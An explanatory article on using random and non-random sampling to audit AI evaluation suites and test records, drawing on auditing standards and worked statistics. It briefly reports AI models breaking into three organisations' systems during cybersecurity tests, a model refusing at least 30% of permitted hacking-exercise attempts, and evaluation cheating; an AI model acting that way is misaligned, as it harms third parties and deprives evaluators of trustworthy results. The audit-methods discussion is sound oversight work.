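# Inference from non-random samples when auditing AI evaluation suites and safety test records

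## What does an audit of AI evaluations check, and what is a sample meant to show?

An AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and academic groups run their own. The scores inform decisions about whether to deploy a system and with what safeguards. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* links these results to the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It also warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to release.

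An audit of an AI evaluation checks whether its scores can be trusted. The auditor examines the tasks, the answer keys, the scoring programs and the records of the runs. Auditors rarely examine all of this material. They check a sample and draw a conclusion about the whole, much as a financial auditor reads a few hundred invoices and gives an opinion on a year's accounts. Whether that conclusion holds depends heavily on how the auditor chose the sample.

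### Suites and records

An evaluation suite is a set of test items, with their answer keys or scoring programs, that measures an AI system. SWE-Bench Pro, a coding suite, has 731 tasks in its public part, all taken from the history of feature changes in real software projects. Each item contains a written description of the feature, a reference solution and a set of tests that the model does not see. A model passes if its code satisfies the new tests without breaking what worked before. (OpenAI once recommended this suite and has since retracted the recommendation because of broken tasks.)

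A test record documents one run of a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested agents based on nine models on 71 private hacking exercises, with ten attempts per agent at each, which produced 6,390 records. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools in a loop, and in these exercises it has to find and submit a secret string called the flag. According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, each transcript starts with a message about the agent's role and another with the task. The model's messages follow, which may include hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call, and the tool's output appears after each call. The run ends when the agent submits the right flag, exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once, or uses 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Most transcripts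 ran to between 100 and 800 messages. A log file contains the transcript along with the status of the run, the task and model settings, the target answer, the score, the token usage and any error, according to *Eval Logs*, a manual page for AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect.

### What counts as a defect

A defect is a fault that makes an item or record unfit for its use, under a definition set before the audit. Financial auditors call this a "deviation". Some defects are in the suite and affect every run on the item, while others occur in a single run.

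The plainest defect is a wrong answer key. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred AI model, includes an audit of Arabic test suites in which three AI models reviewed suspect questions. For about half of the items the audit removed, at least two of the three models marked the key as wrong. The report also cites ArabicMMLU, an older suite in which wrong keys cap the achievable score at about 96%.

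Scoring programs can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an item that asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, while the scoring script looked for the drug name "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. The item had passed several rounds of human review, and the suite's makers later confirmed the fault. A test may also check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an earlier project on the coding suite SWE-bench that exposed incorrect solutions the suite had accepted, by adding tests and repairing the program that read the test logs. Rejecting correct work lowers scores, which makes a system look safer than it is on a suite of dangerous capabilities, while accepting incorrect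 work raises scores, which has the same effect on a suite that measures good behaviour.

A task may also be ambiguous. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt to "sort the records" with a test that accepts only descending order by a second key that the prompt doesn't mention. Two sensible readers would produce different answers, and at least one would fail.

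Other defects are in the record. A run is mis-scored when the item is sound and the answer is right but the scorer misreads it. AISI's *Log Viewer* gives an example in which "1,242" and "1242.00" are treated as different numbers. A record may also be partly or wholly missing. The release notes for Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, mention a fix for truncated logs that the software had previously read as empty. Someone may also have altered a record after the run, and the remaining record may not show the change. In financial auditing, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), issued by the Irish audit supervisor IAASA, requires an auditor to count a selected item as a deviation if neither the planned procedure nor a suitable alternative can be applied to it, for example because a document is lost.

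Undocumented settings are harder to notice. *CORE-Bench Hard* tests whether models can reproduce published research. Its maintainers report that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better with a different scaffold (the software that runs the model in a loop and passes it tools), especially after they corrected a few grading errors by hand. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the scaffold is named. Documenting a setting doesn't guarantee that it takes effect, either. AISI set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model in its study, but two of them barely used the reasoning mode.

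The auditor has to define a defect first, because the same record can be sound for one use and defective for another. In the AISI study, one model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. These records can't support a claim about what the model can do, and AISI called the refusals a serious fault in its results. But the refusals would be the finding in a study of how the model responds to requests for help with hacking. How severe an issue must be to count as a defect matters as much. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 suites. It flagged 25.7% as having a major issue and a further 15.1% as having only minor ones, so the flagged share is 25.7% or 40.8%, depending on whether minor issues count. Both figures rest on automated flags, which can be wrong. When the researchers checked eleven findings on one suite by hand, eight held up in full.

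### Why auditors read only a part

Competent review is slow. For its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five experienced software engineers review each of 286 tasks selected by an automated filter, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Reviewing every public task this way would have taken 3,655.

Test records are even harder to check in full, because there are so many and they are so long. Many of AISI's transcripts contain more than 10,000 words, so at 250 words a minute each takes at least forty minutes just to read. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and other bodies, calls reading every transcript in a large dataset impractical. CAISI (2025) reached the same view when it looked for cheating in its own evaluations, and used AI reviewers to help with the search. Developers hold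 far more transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic learned this from a review of more than 141,000 runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). After a further incident, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which the company gave to its model Claude for a second reading.

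Access also limits what an audit can check. AISI keeps its hacking exercises private, and an outside auditor of any developer's runs can examine only what the developer, a contract or the law makes available.

Financial auditors accept some uncertainty for much the same reasons. In *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards for listed companies in the United States, weighs the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm a wrong conclusion would do. If the harm is too great, the auditor has to examine everything.

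### The terms of sampling

Suppose a developer runs a new model on 100 hacking tasks, ten times each, and keeps a record of each of the 1,000 runs. An auditor wants to draw a conclusion about all 1,000 records, so they are the population. The auditor wants to know the defect rate, which is the share of the population that is defective. If 80 records are defective, though nobody knows it, the defect rate is 8%.

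The auditor samples from a list, called the sampling frame, which is often incomplete. If 40 runs crashed and never reached the developer's index, and 20 of those 40 records are defective, the frame holds 960 records with 60 defects, a rate of 6.25%. No sample from it can reveal anything about the missing 40. The PCAOB likewise notes that an auditor cannot detect omitted accounting entries by sampling the recorded ones, and has to select from a source that includes them. For test runs, that source might be a bill for computing time. Analysts sometimes shorten the list on purpose. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues first drop incomplete runs, which is reasonable for a study of refusals but narrows the population to runs that finished.

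Suppose the developer now restores the 40 records, so that the frame matches the population, and the auditor has time to check 100 records. The auditor can choose them in several ways.

In a random sample, chance decides which records the auditor checks, and each record's probability of selection is known. Here a computer draws 100 of the 1,000 record numbers, so each record has a one in ten chance of being checked. The everyday sense of "random" is looser, and Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, advise that any selection made without a random number generator is probably not random. A convenience sample consists of records that were easy to get or open, such as the 100 shortest transcripts. In haphazard selection, the auditor scrolls through the list and picks records by hand, following no stated rule but trying to avoid bias. The PCAOB accepts this as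 one way to get a representative sample, whereas IAASA rules it out wherever the auditor intends to apply probability theory to the result. A targeted sample consists of records that look suspect for some reason, such as a failed run or an automated flag. In this example, a scan has flagged exactly 100 records.

| Choice of 100 records (invented figures) | Defective records among them | Rate the sample suggests |
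|---|---|---|
| Random: drawn by computer | about 8, more or fewer by chance | about 8% |
| Convenience: the shortest transcripts | 2 | 2% |
| Haphazard: picked by hand from the list | 5 | 5% |
| Targeted: the flagged records | 40 | 40% |

Sampling error is the chance difference between a random sample and its population. If the auditor drew many such samples, about two-thirds would contain between 6 and 10 defective records. The auditor can calculate the likely size of this error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

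The 2% and the 40% are wrong for another reason, selection bias, which is error that arises when a record's chance of being checked is related to whether it is defective. Short transcripts understate the defect rate because little had time to go wrong in those runs, while flagged records overstate it because they were flagged for looking bad. The 5% from the haphazard sample may be off because of bias or chance, and the auditor can't tell which from the sample.

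Reviewer error occurs when whoever checks the records misses a defect or calls a sound record defective. It can occur even without sampling. If 80 of 1,000 records are defective, an auditor who reads them all but overlooks one defect in four will report 60 defects, or 6% instead of 8%. Programs used as reviewers also make errors. Dubois and colleagues counted refusals by searching transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", then found clear refusals that contained none of the keywords.

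### Finding defects and estimating their rate

An auditor may want a list of defects to repair, or may want to know how many defects there are. A sample that is good for finding defects is often unsuitable for estimating their number.

When the aim is repair, the best sample is the one with the most defects. In the invented suite, the 100 flagged records are a tenth of the total but contain half of all the defects, while a random draw of 100 would contain about 8. Practical advice therefore tends to favour suspicious records. Dubois and colleagues suggest opening runs that hit a token limit, succeeded in oddly few steps, or solved hard tasks while failing easy ones. Anthropic's scan was a search of this type. Baltes and Ralph defend non-random selection where it fits the purpose, and call general disparagement of it "capricious".

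The flagged sample gives a poor estimate of the overall defect rate, though. Its rate is 40%, five times the true one, and it provides no information about the 900 records without a flag. Those contain another 40 defects, but the auditor would have seen the same flagged records if the other 900 had contained none, or 400. PCAOB's *AS 1105* states that testing items because they are suspicious or unusual is not audit sampling, and that the results "cannot be projected to the entire population".

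Even when it is used only to search for defects, a targeted audit misses those in items it doesn't target. The *Jais 3* audit could not detect defects in items where all the selected models' answers matched the key. If a key is wrong and the models make the same mistake, the item stays in the suite.

People who act on a score need to know what share of its records are defective. Suppose the developer requires extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in 20% of the hacking runs, and the model is recorded as succeeding in 150 of the 1,000, or 15%. If the 80 defective records are all successes that the scorer entered as failures, the true figure is 23%, which is above the threshold. If they are all failures entered as successes, it is 7%. With only 8 defective records, the true figure would be between 14.2% and 15.8%, so the model would stay below the threshold. Shifts as large as those in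 the first case do occur in practice. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the expert-level question suite Humanity's Last Exam, raised the scores of eight models by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items with faulty questions or answers.

AISI's study of its hacking exercises did well at finding notable features in the transcripts but did much less to establish how common they were. Staff first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks and found refusals and models that gave up midway. They then counted some of these features by keyword and used an AI scan to look for others in a subset of the records. AISI lists the lack of a tighter protocol for the manual review as a limitation. It notes that such a protocol could have specified how to sample the transcripts so that staff could put statistical limits on how common a feature was among all 6,390.

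## How does a random sample support a conclusion about records nobody checked?

A random sample supports a conclusion about unchecked records because chance alone decided which ones the auditor saw. Suppose 5% of a large set of test records are defective. Each record drawn at random then has a 95% chance of being sound, and the chance that all 59 records in a sample are sound is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. A higher defect rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so an auditor who draws 59 records and finds no defect can conclude that the rate is probably below 5%.

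The argument requires no assumption about where the defects are, who caused them or what kind of run they occur in, because the probabilities come from the auditor's own random numbers, which are unrelated to these things. Financial auditors call the method attribute sampling because they record whether each item has a certain attribute, such as a defect, not how large an error is.

### Planning the sample

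We can try the method on the invented set of 1,000 hacking runs. The model has 150 recorded successes, and the developer requires extra safeguards at 200.

The auditor first defines the defect. AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide for American accountants, gives "a paid invoice that has not been stamped 'Paid'" as a good definition and "lack of effective cancellation of supporting documents" as a poor one. The company's procedure requires a stamp on the invoice but not on the supporting documents, so a supporting document without a stamp does not depart from the procedure. For the hacking runs, a workable definition would be a record whose score (success or failure) does not match its transcript, while "an unreliable record" would be too vague.

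The population here is all 1,000 records. The auditor must also choose the sampling unit, the individual item that is drawn, which could be a whole run or one tool call within a run. In AICPA's example of an invoice with ten lines, an auditor who draws invoices has to test every line on each invoice drawn, while one who draws lines tests only those lines. Drawing tool calls would mean less reading, but it would give a defect rate for tool calls, and the developer's threshold applies to runs, so the unit has to be the run. The auditor then checks that the sampling frame contains all 1,000 runs.

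The tolerable rate should follow from the decision that rests on the records. In the worst case, every defect in the hacking runs is a success recorded as a failure. With 49 such defects, the model would have 199 true successes and stay below the threshold of 200, which one more defect would bring it to. The tolerable rate is therefore 4.9%. For financial controls, the PCAOB suggests 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests provide part of the assurance.

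The confidence level limits the risk of approving records whose defect rate is above the tolerable rate. At 95% confidence, that risk is at most 5%. The PCAOB mentions risks of 5% to 10% for auditors who prefer to quantify the risk.

The third number is the defect rate the auditor expects to find. It matters because a sample just large enough to pass with no defects will fail if it contains one. The table shows how many records an auditor needs at 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, for each number of defects the plan allows. The last column shows how often a large set with a true defect rate of only 1% would pass.

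| Defects allowed | Records needed | Chance that a set with 1% defects passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

With the smallest sample, an auditor would therefore reject a good set almost half the time. The PCAOB treats these false alarms as a problem of efficiency because further work will usually correct them, whereas passing a bad set makes the audit ineffective. For an AI developer, a false alarm means more expert review and perhaps a delayed release, so a larger sample may cost less in the end.

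### Drawing and testing

The simplest way to draw a random sample is to number the records and let a computer pick numbers at random. AICPA also describes systematic sampling, in which the auditor picks a random starting point and then takes records at a fixed interval. This works unless the interval matches a pattern in the list. If the 1,000 hacking records are listed by task, with ten attempts at each in order, an auditor who takes every tenth record will get the same attempt at every task. If defects are more common in later attempts, because a server slowed down or a disk filled up, a sample of only first attempts will miss them.

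The auditor then applies the same test to every record drawn. A record that is long, dull or hard to follow has to stay in the sample, because if the auditor swapped it for an easier one, the sample would no longer be random.

### The upper limit

Suppose the auditor has checked *n* records and found *k* defects. The upper limit is the defect rate at which a sample with *k* or fewer defects would be just rare enough to rule out. At 95% confidence, "rare enough" means a probability of 5%. If the population is large, the upper limit *p* solves the binomial equation:

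$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

Each term in the sum is the probability of finding exactly *i* defects in *n* draws when the defect rate is *p*. For a sample with no defects only the first term remains, and the equation simplifies to:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is close to 3 divided by *n*. For larger values of *k*, a spreadsheet or statistics program can find the solution. The limits below are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk is that the true rate is higher than the limit.

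| Records checked | Defects found | Observed rate | Upper limit | At or below a tolerable rate of 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 4.95% | Yes |
| 299 | 0 | 0% | 0.997% | Yes |
| 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% | No |
| 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% | No |
| 124 | 2 | 1.6% | 4.99% | Yes |

The 95% means that if auditors applied the method to many sets of records, the limit would fall below the true defect rate in at most 5% of cases. An auditor can't tell from the sample whether the present case is one of them.

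The sample with two defects in 60 fails the test even though its defect rate of 3.3%, the best single estimate of the true rate, is below the tolerable 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, 42% of all samples of 60 would contain two defects or fewer, so the result can't rule out a rate of 5%. It can't rule out 8% or 10% either. The PCAOB's own example also uses a sample of 60. If the sample has no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low, and if it has two or more, that the risk is unacceptably high. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, but the formula gives an upper limit of 7.7% at 95% confidence and 6.3% at 90%, so the sample fails at either level.

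The sample of 124 records passes with two defects, but the sample of 60 fails with the same number. A report therefore needs to give both the number of defects found and the number of records checked.

### Small populations

The binomial formula treats each draw as if the earlier ones had used up nothing. In a small population they use up a good deal, and the unchecked remainder has less room for defects. The exact calculation then uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. For a population of *N* records, the upper limit is the largest number of defects *D* for which

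$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{\binom{D}{i}\binom{N-D}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}\ \ge\ 0.05$$

and dividing *D* by *N* gives the rate. If an auditor drew 30 of AISI's 71 hacking exercises and found them all sound, the binomial limit would be 9.5%. The hypergeometric limit is five exercises, or 7.0%.

For the 1,000 hacking runs the correction is small but happens to matter. If 59 records are clean, the limit is 48 defects, or 4.8%. At worst the model then has 198 true successes, which is just under the 200 that would trigger extra safeguards, and the audit supports the developer's decision. (In the version of this set with 80 defective records, the auditor would be very unlikely to get this result. The chance of drawing 59 clean records from it is below 1%.)

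The correction becomes negligible in large populations. Fifty-nine clean records drawn from the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's search would give a limit of 4.95%, practically the same as 59 drawn from 100,000. The percentage of the population sampled barely affects the limit, though readers often object that it is tiny. AUASB's *ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2009), an Australian standard that follows the international one, lists the effect of population size on sample size as negligible for large populations.

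### What to do with the defects found

Once the auditor has compared the upper limit with the tolerable rate, the PCAOB also expects them to consider the nature and cause of each deviation, including whether it was an error or deliberate. The same defect in two records may call for different responses depending on the cause. If the scorer misread a comma in a number, the auditor can search the whole population for answers with commas and correct them. If someone changed a failed run to a pass by hand, the rest of that person's records are in doubt, and the developer's account of how it keeps records may be too.

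AUASB allows an auditor to treat a defect as a one-off and remove it from the count only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after further work has given the auditor a high degree of certainty that the defect doesn't represent others. The restriction makes sense statistically because the formula relies on counting every defect in the random sample. An auditor who finds two defects in 60 records and excludes both would report a limit of 4.9% instead of 10.1%.

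### What the auditing standards require

The basic requirement is that every item in the population has a chance of being selected. AUASB's standard and the PCAOB both call for this, and the PCAOB adds that the items should ideally come from the entire period under audit. An auditor who draws only from an AI developer's most recent runs would not meet this requirement for a conclusion about the whole year.

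The formulas above require more than a chance of selection. AUASB defines statistical sampling as selecting items at random and using probability theory to evaluate the results, including to measure sampling risk. An approach that lacks either is non-statistical. Both AUASB and the PCAOB permit non-statistical sampling, but an auditor who picks 60 records by hand has no basis for a 95% upper limit, even if the calculation is correct.

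When a sampled record can't be tested, the auditor's next step depends on whether the test applies to it. AUASB gives the example of a voided cheque in a test of payment approvals. If the cheque was properly voided, it needed no approval, and the auditor draws a replacement. The test does apply to a lost document, so AUASB and IAASA require the auditor to count it as a deviation if no suitable alternative test exists. The PCAOB says that the auditor should "ordinarily" do so, and should also consider why the test was impossible.

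Among AI test records, a run that an operator cancelled before the model received the task resembles the voided cheque, while a completed run with a missing transcript resembles the lost document. The difference can change the audit's result. Suppose an auditor draws 60 records, finds 58 of them sound and can't open the other two. Dropping those two gives an upper limit of 5.0% on the defect rate, while counting them as defects gives 10.1%. Counting them guards against the possibility that the records are missing because something went wrong in those runs, but it may overstate the defect rate if the files were lost for an unrelated reason. An auditor who wants an estimate as well as a pass or fail can report both figures.

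An amendment to the PCAOB's sampling standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 and changes only the paragraph on nonsampling risk, which includes reviewer error. That paragraph refers to the rules on quality control in audit firms, and CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year* lists the amendment among the changes that accompany the new quality control standard, QC 1000. *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* (Prickett, 2026) reports that the US securities regulator approved further changes to QC 1000 in November 2026 but kept the December date.

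### What large audit firms do

The standards let the auditor choose the confidence level, the tolerable deviation rate and the number of deviations to plan for. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked the national offices of six international firms, including the Big Four, which values they use when they test controls. Five gave figures. Four of them used confidence levels of 90% or 95%, and the fifth used a range from 60% to 90%. Tolerable rates were between 5% and 10%. Almost all the firms planned for no deviations, and one firm allowed for up to one deviation. At confidence levels of 90% and above, these inputs lead to samples of 22 to 59 items.

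A sample of 22 is enough to show, at 90% confidence, that no more than 10% of items deviate. That may suit a financial audit, where the auditor usually has other evidence about the same accounts. An auditor of AI test records who has only the sample would need a stricter standard. The hacking example shows that a tolerable rate of 10% could be twice the highest rate acceptable for the decision.

The firms disagreed on what to do when a deviation turns up. Two told Christensen and colleagues that the auditor can double the sample and accept the control if no more deviations appear. Another said that it typically doesn't expand the sample, because more deviations are likely to follow. Allowing a second round raises the risk of accepting a control that fails too often. If a control fails 10% of the time, a sample of 22 will contain no deviations in 9.8% of draws, and the control will wrongly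 pass. If the auditor also accepts one deviation in the first 22 items when the next 22 have none, the control passes in 12.2% of draws, which exceeds the 10% risk the auditor planned to accept. An auditor who wants the option of a second round should calculate the sample sizes for both rounds together in advance.

### A random sample of a real suite

BIRD is a widely used suite for testing systems that turn questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each task has a question, a database and a reference query that serves as the answer key. A scoring program runs the system's query and the reference query and compares the results. One task asks for the account numbers of the oldest female clients with the lowest average salary. Several accounts qualify, but the reference query returns only one, so a system that correctly lists them all would fail.

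In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) randomly drew 200 of the 1,534 tasks in BIRD's development set. Two doctoral students reviewed each task independently, and two professors settled the disagreements. The team found 68 erroneous tasks, or 34.0% of the sample.

A two-sided interval is more useful here than an upper limit, since nobody would claim that this suite has few defects. With the 5% risk divided equally between the two ends, the binomial formula gives 27.5% to 41.0%. Because the sample covers 13% of the population, the hypergeometric version is slightly narrower, at 27.9% to 40.5%, or between 428 and 622 defective tasks. Even the lower end is almost three times the highest tolerable rate that the audit firms reported. It is also very high for a suite on which, according to Zhou and colleagues, the leading systems' scores differ by only 1 to 3 percentage points. The 200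 reviews were more than enough to show that the suite has a serious problem. Measuring the defect rate to within 3 points would have taken about 590 reviews.

The researchers also collected 109 tasks they had reason to suspect because BIRD's maintainers had later changed the reference query and the new query gave a different result. All 109 were erroneous. Combined with the random sample, they form a set of 298 tasks (some tasks are in both groups), of which 166, or 56%, are erroneous. That figure describes a set built to test error detectors, so the researchers rightly estimated the suite's defect rate from the random sample alone.

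The interval applies to the sampled version of BIRD, a copy from an earlier project that differs from the original release in 103 tasks. BIRD's maintainers published a corrected version in November 2025, which changed 21 of the 68 erroneous tasks in the sample and left 47 as they were. Because the 200 sampled tasks were drawn at random, those 47 also support a conclusion about the tasks nobody sampled. With 95% confidence, at least 18.6% of the development set had errors that the update left unchanged.

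Sampling error explains only part of the disagreement about BIRD. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found 106 errors in the development set (6.9%) and another that found 768 (50.1%). Both rates are well outside the interval from 27.9% to 40.5%, so an unlucky sample is a poor explanation for the gap. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to differences in method and in the definition of an error, which random selection can't remove.

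To check that their sample was representative, the researchers compared its task difficulty and databases with those of the full development set. They used chi-square tests, which assess whether two distributions differ by more than chance would produce. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.124 for difficulty and 0.999 for database), and the researchers took this as evidence that the sample is unbiased.

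The comparison can catch mistakes in drawing the sample. If a programming error had selected the first 200 tasks in a file sorted by database, the test would have revealed the error. But the comparison can't show that the sample contains the right share of defective tasks, because nobody knows that share for the full set. Two tasks can have the same difficulty and use the same database even though only one has a correct reference query. A non-significant result is also weak evidence of a match, since a test on 200 tasks can miss moderate differences.

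The sample matches the full set unusually closely on databases. Only a few simple random draws in a thousand would match as closely as a p-value of 0.999 implies. The researchers may have balanced the draw across databases, which would do no harm and might narrow the interval slightly. Either way, the support for the 34% comes from the random draw. Someone who picked 200 easy-to-check tasks by hand to match the mix of difficulty and databases could have passed both tests and still been far off on the defect rate.

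## Why does a convenience sample mislead, and why does a larger one not help?

A convenience sample misleads when the records that are easy to check have a different defect rate from the rest. In 2018, Xiao-Li Meng published a formula that gives the exact size of this error for any sample, however the auditor chose it. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to compare methods for surveys without random selection.

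### Where the error comes from

Suppose a developer holds 10,000 test records, of which 1,000 are defective. An auditor checks 2,000 of them because their files are small and open quickly. Defective records more often have large or damaged files, so the auditor checks a smaller share of the defective records than of the sound ones.

| Invented figures | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
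| Checked | 140 | 1,860 | 2,000 |
| Not checked | 860 | 7,140 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The auditor finds 140 defects in 2,000 records, a rate of 7%, when the true rate is 10%. A mild preference for sound records was enough to cause this error, with the auditor checking 20.7% of the sound records and 14% of the defective ones.

To derive the formula, we set *r* to 1 for each record the auditor checked and 0 for the rest, and *y* to 1 for each defective record and 0 for the rest. The average of *r* over the population is *f*, the share checked (0.2 here), and the average of *y* is *p*, the defect rate (0.1). The product *ry* is 1 only for the 140 defective records that the auditor checked, so its average over all 10,000 records is 0.014. Dividing that by *f* gives the defect rate in the sample, 7%.

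If selection had nothing to do with defects, the average of *ry* would be *f* times *p*, or 0.02. The difference between the actual average and this product is the covariance of *r* and *y*, which is −0.006. Dividing the covariance by *f* gives the error of the sample, which is −0.03, or 3 percentage points too low:

$$\hat p - p=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,y)}{f}$$

A covariance equals the correlation *ρ* multiplied by the two standard deviations. Since *r* is always 0 or 1 and has an average of *f*, its standard deviation is the square root of *f*(1−*f*). Substituting this gives Meng's identity:

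$$\hat p - p=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma_y$$

In the example, the standard deviation of *y* is 0.3, the square root is 2 and the correlation is −0.05. Their product is −0.03, as before.

Meng calls *ρ* the data defect correlation. "Defect" here means a fault in how the data represent the population, not defective records. Kawano and colleagues describe the three factors as the quality of the data, their quantity and the difficulty of the problem. If the correlation is zero, the error is zero whatever the other two factors are, so some convenience samples are accurate.

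The correlation also depends on the kind of defect. File size may be unrelated to whether a task's answer key is wrong. If so, the 2,000 small files would give a good estimate of how many runs used a wrong key, but they would still give a poor estimate of how many logs are damaged. Evidence that a convenience sample works for one kind of defect therefore doesn't show that it works for another.

### What the 2,000 records are worth

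We can express the error as an effective sample size, the number of random records that would typically give an error as large. A random sample of *m* records from a large population has a typical error of *σ<sub>y</sub>* divided by the square root of *m*. Setting this equal to the size of the error in Meng's identity and solving for *m* gives:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho^{2}}$$

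In the example, this is 0.25 divided by 0.0025, or 100, so the auditor's 2,000 records gave an estimate about as accurate as one from 100 random records. A random sample of 2,000 would typically have missed the true rate by 0.6 percentage points instead of 3.

The usual calculations give the auditor no hint of this. The standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

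which for 140 defects in 2,000 records runs from 5.9% to 8.1%. The true rate of 10% is far outside it, more than five standard errors from the estimate. The one-sided upper limit is 8.0%, so an auditor with a tolerable rate of 9% would approve these records. The formula for the interval covers only sampling error, on the assumption that chance selected the records, and it has no term for *ρ*.

A random sample of 100 with ten defects would have given an interval of 4.1% to 15.9%. That is too wide for many decisions, but it accurately reflects how uncertain the auditor should be about the defect rate.

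### Why reading more does not repair it

Suppose the auditor consistently favors sound records, so that each one is about one and a half times as likely to be selected as each defective one. The table compares three stages of the audit, and the defect rate in the sample is 7% at each stage.

| Records checked | Defects found | Correlation | Usual 95% interval | Does it include 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
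| 200 | 14 | −0.014 | 3.5% to 10.5% | Yes |
| 2,000 | 140 | −0.050 | 5.9% to 8.1% | No |
| 4,000 | 280 | −0.082 | 6.2% to 7.8% | No |

The estimate stays 3 points too low because each new batch of records has the same bias as the last. The effective sample size is 100 in all three rows. Only the interval changes, and it narrows around the wrong value, so it includes the true value at 200 records but not at 2,000.

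*Six Statistical Senses* (Craiu, Gong and Meng, 2022) calls it a fallacy to assume that more data must give better results. *Robust and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (Rafei, Elliott and Flannagan, 2022) explains that as a biased sample grows, bias makes up a larger share of the total error. In the table, bias accounts for about 73% of the expected squared error at 200 records and 97% at 2,000.

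Reading more records does help eventually, when the easy ones run out and the auditor has to open the difficult ones. The error falls to zero once the auditor has read all 10,000. But if the correlation stayed at −0.05, the auditor would have to check about 6,900 records to bring the error down to 1 point. A random sample of about 830 typically does as well.

The problem gets worse as the population grows. In a random sample, the correlation is typically about 1 divided by the square root of the population size, or 0.01 for 10,000 records and 0.001 for a million. But there is no reason to expect the correlation created by an auditor's preference for small files to shrink as the archive grows. Kawano and colleagues give the example of a sample of 3 million from a population of 300 million, where a correlation of only 0.005 reduces the effective sample size to about 400. They quote Meng, "the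 more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." AI developers' archives have reached this scale. Anthropic, for example, has searched 481 million transcripts.

An auditor can't calculate the correlation from the sample alone. In the example, the estimate of 7% would be right if the 8,000 unread records contained 560 defects, but it is 3 percentage points too low because they contain 860. The 2,000 records the auditor read are the same in both cases. A statistical correction therefore needs other information about the records, or assumptions about how the auditor selected them.

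### A poll of 2.4 million

The best-known failure of a large convenience sample is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. The *Digest*, an American magazine, mailed about 10 million mock ballots before the presidential election and got about 2.4 million back. About 41% of those were for Franklin Roosevelt, and the magazine forecast a clear win for his opponent, Alf Landon. Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote.

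The magazine had taken many of its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, at a time when poorer households often had neither a telephone nor a car. Landon's supporters were also more likely to return their ballots. For both reasons, a person's chance of being counted in the poll was related to which candidate they supported.

About 45.6 million people voted in that election. If we treat everyone who returned a ballot as a voter, the magazine's sample included about 5% of voters, and Meng's identity gives a correlation of roughly −0.1. The effective sample size is about 6. The usual confidence interval would have been 41% plus or minus 0.06 points, but the estimate was 20 points off.

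The *Digest* had named the winner correctly in each of the four previous presidential elections. This record made its method look reliable, but each success showed only that the correlation was small enough in that election. Similarly, an AI auditor who once found that a convenience sample closely matched a full review could not assume the match would hold after the developer changed its logging software or began to run longer tasks.

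### Can a careful person pick a representative sample?

Unlike the auditor in the example, who made no attempt at balance, an auditor who makes a haphazard selection by hand tries to avoid bias. Accounting researchers have run several experiments on whether people can do this.

The statisticians W. Edwards Deming and Herbert Arkin warned in the 1950s that hand-picked samples might be unrepresentative. Some experts on audit sampling responded by advising auditors to enlarge such samples by up to 100%. Hall, Herron and colleagues tested that advice in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size* (2001). They asked 142 final-year accounting students to pick haphazard samples from two simulated populations, one of items in inventory bins and one of vouchers. They then checked whether the students picked some items too often, and whether this problem shrank as the samples grew.

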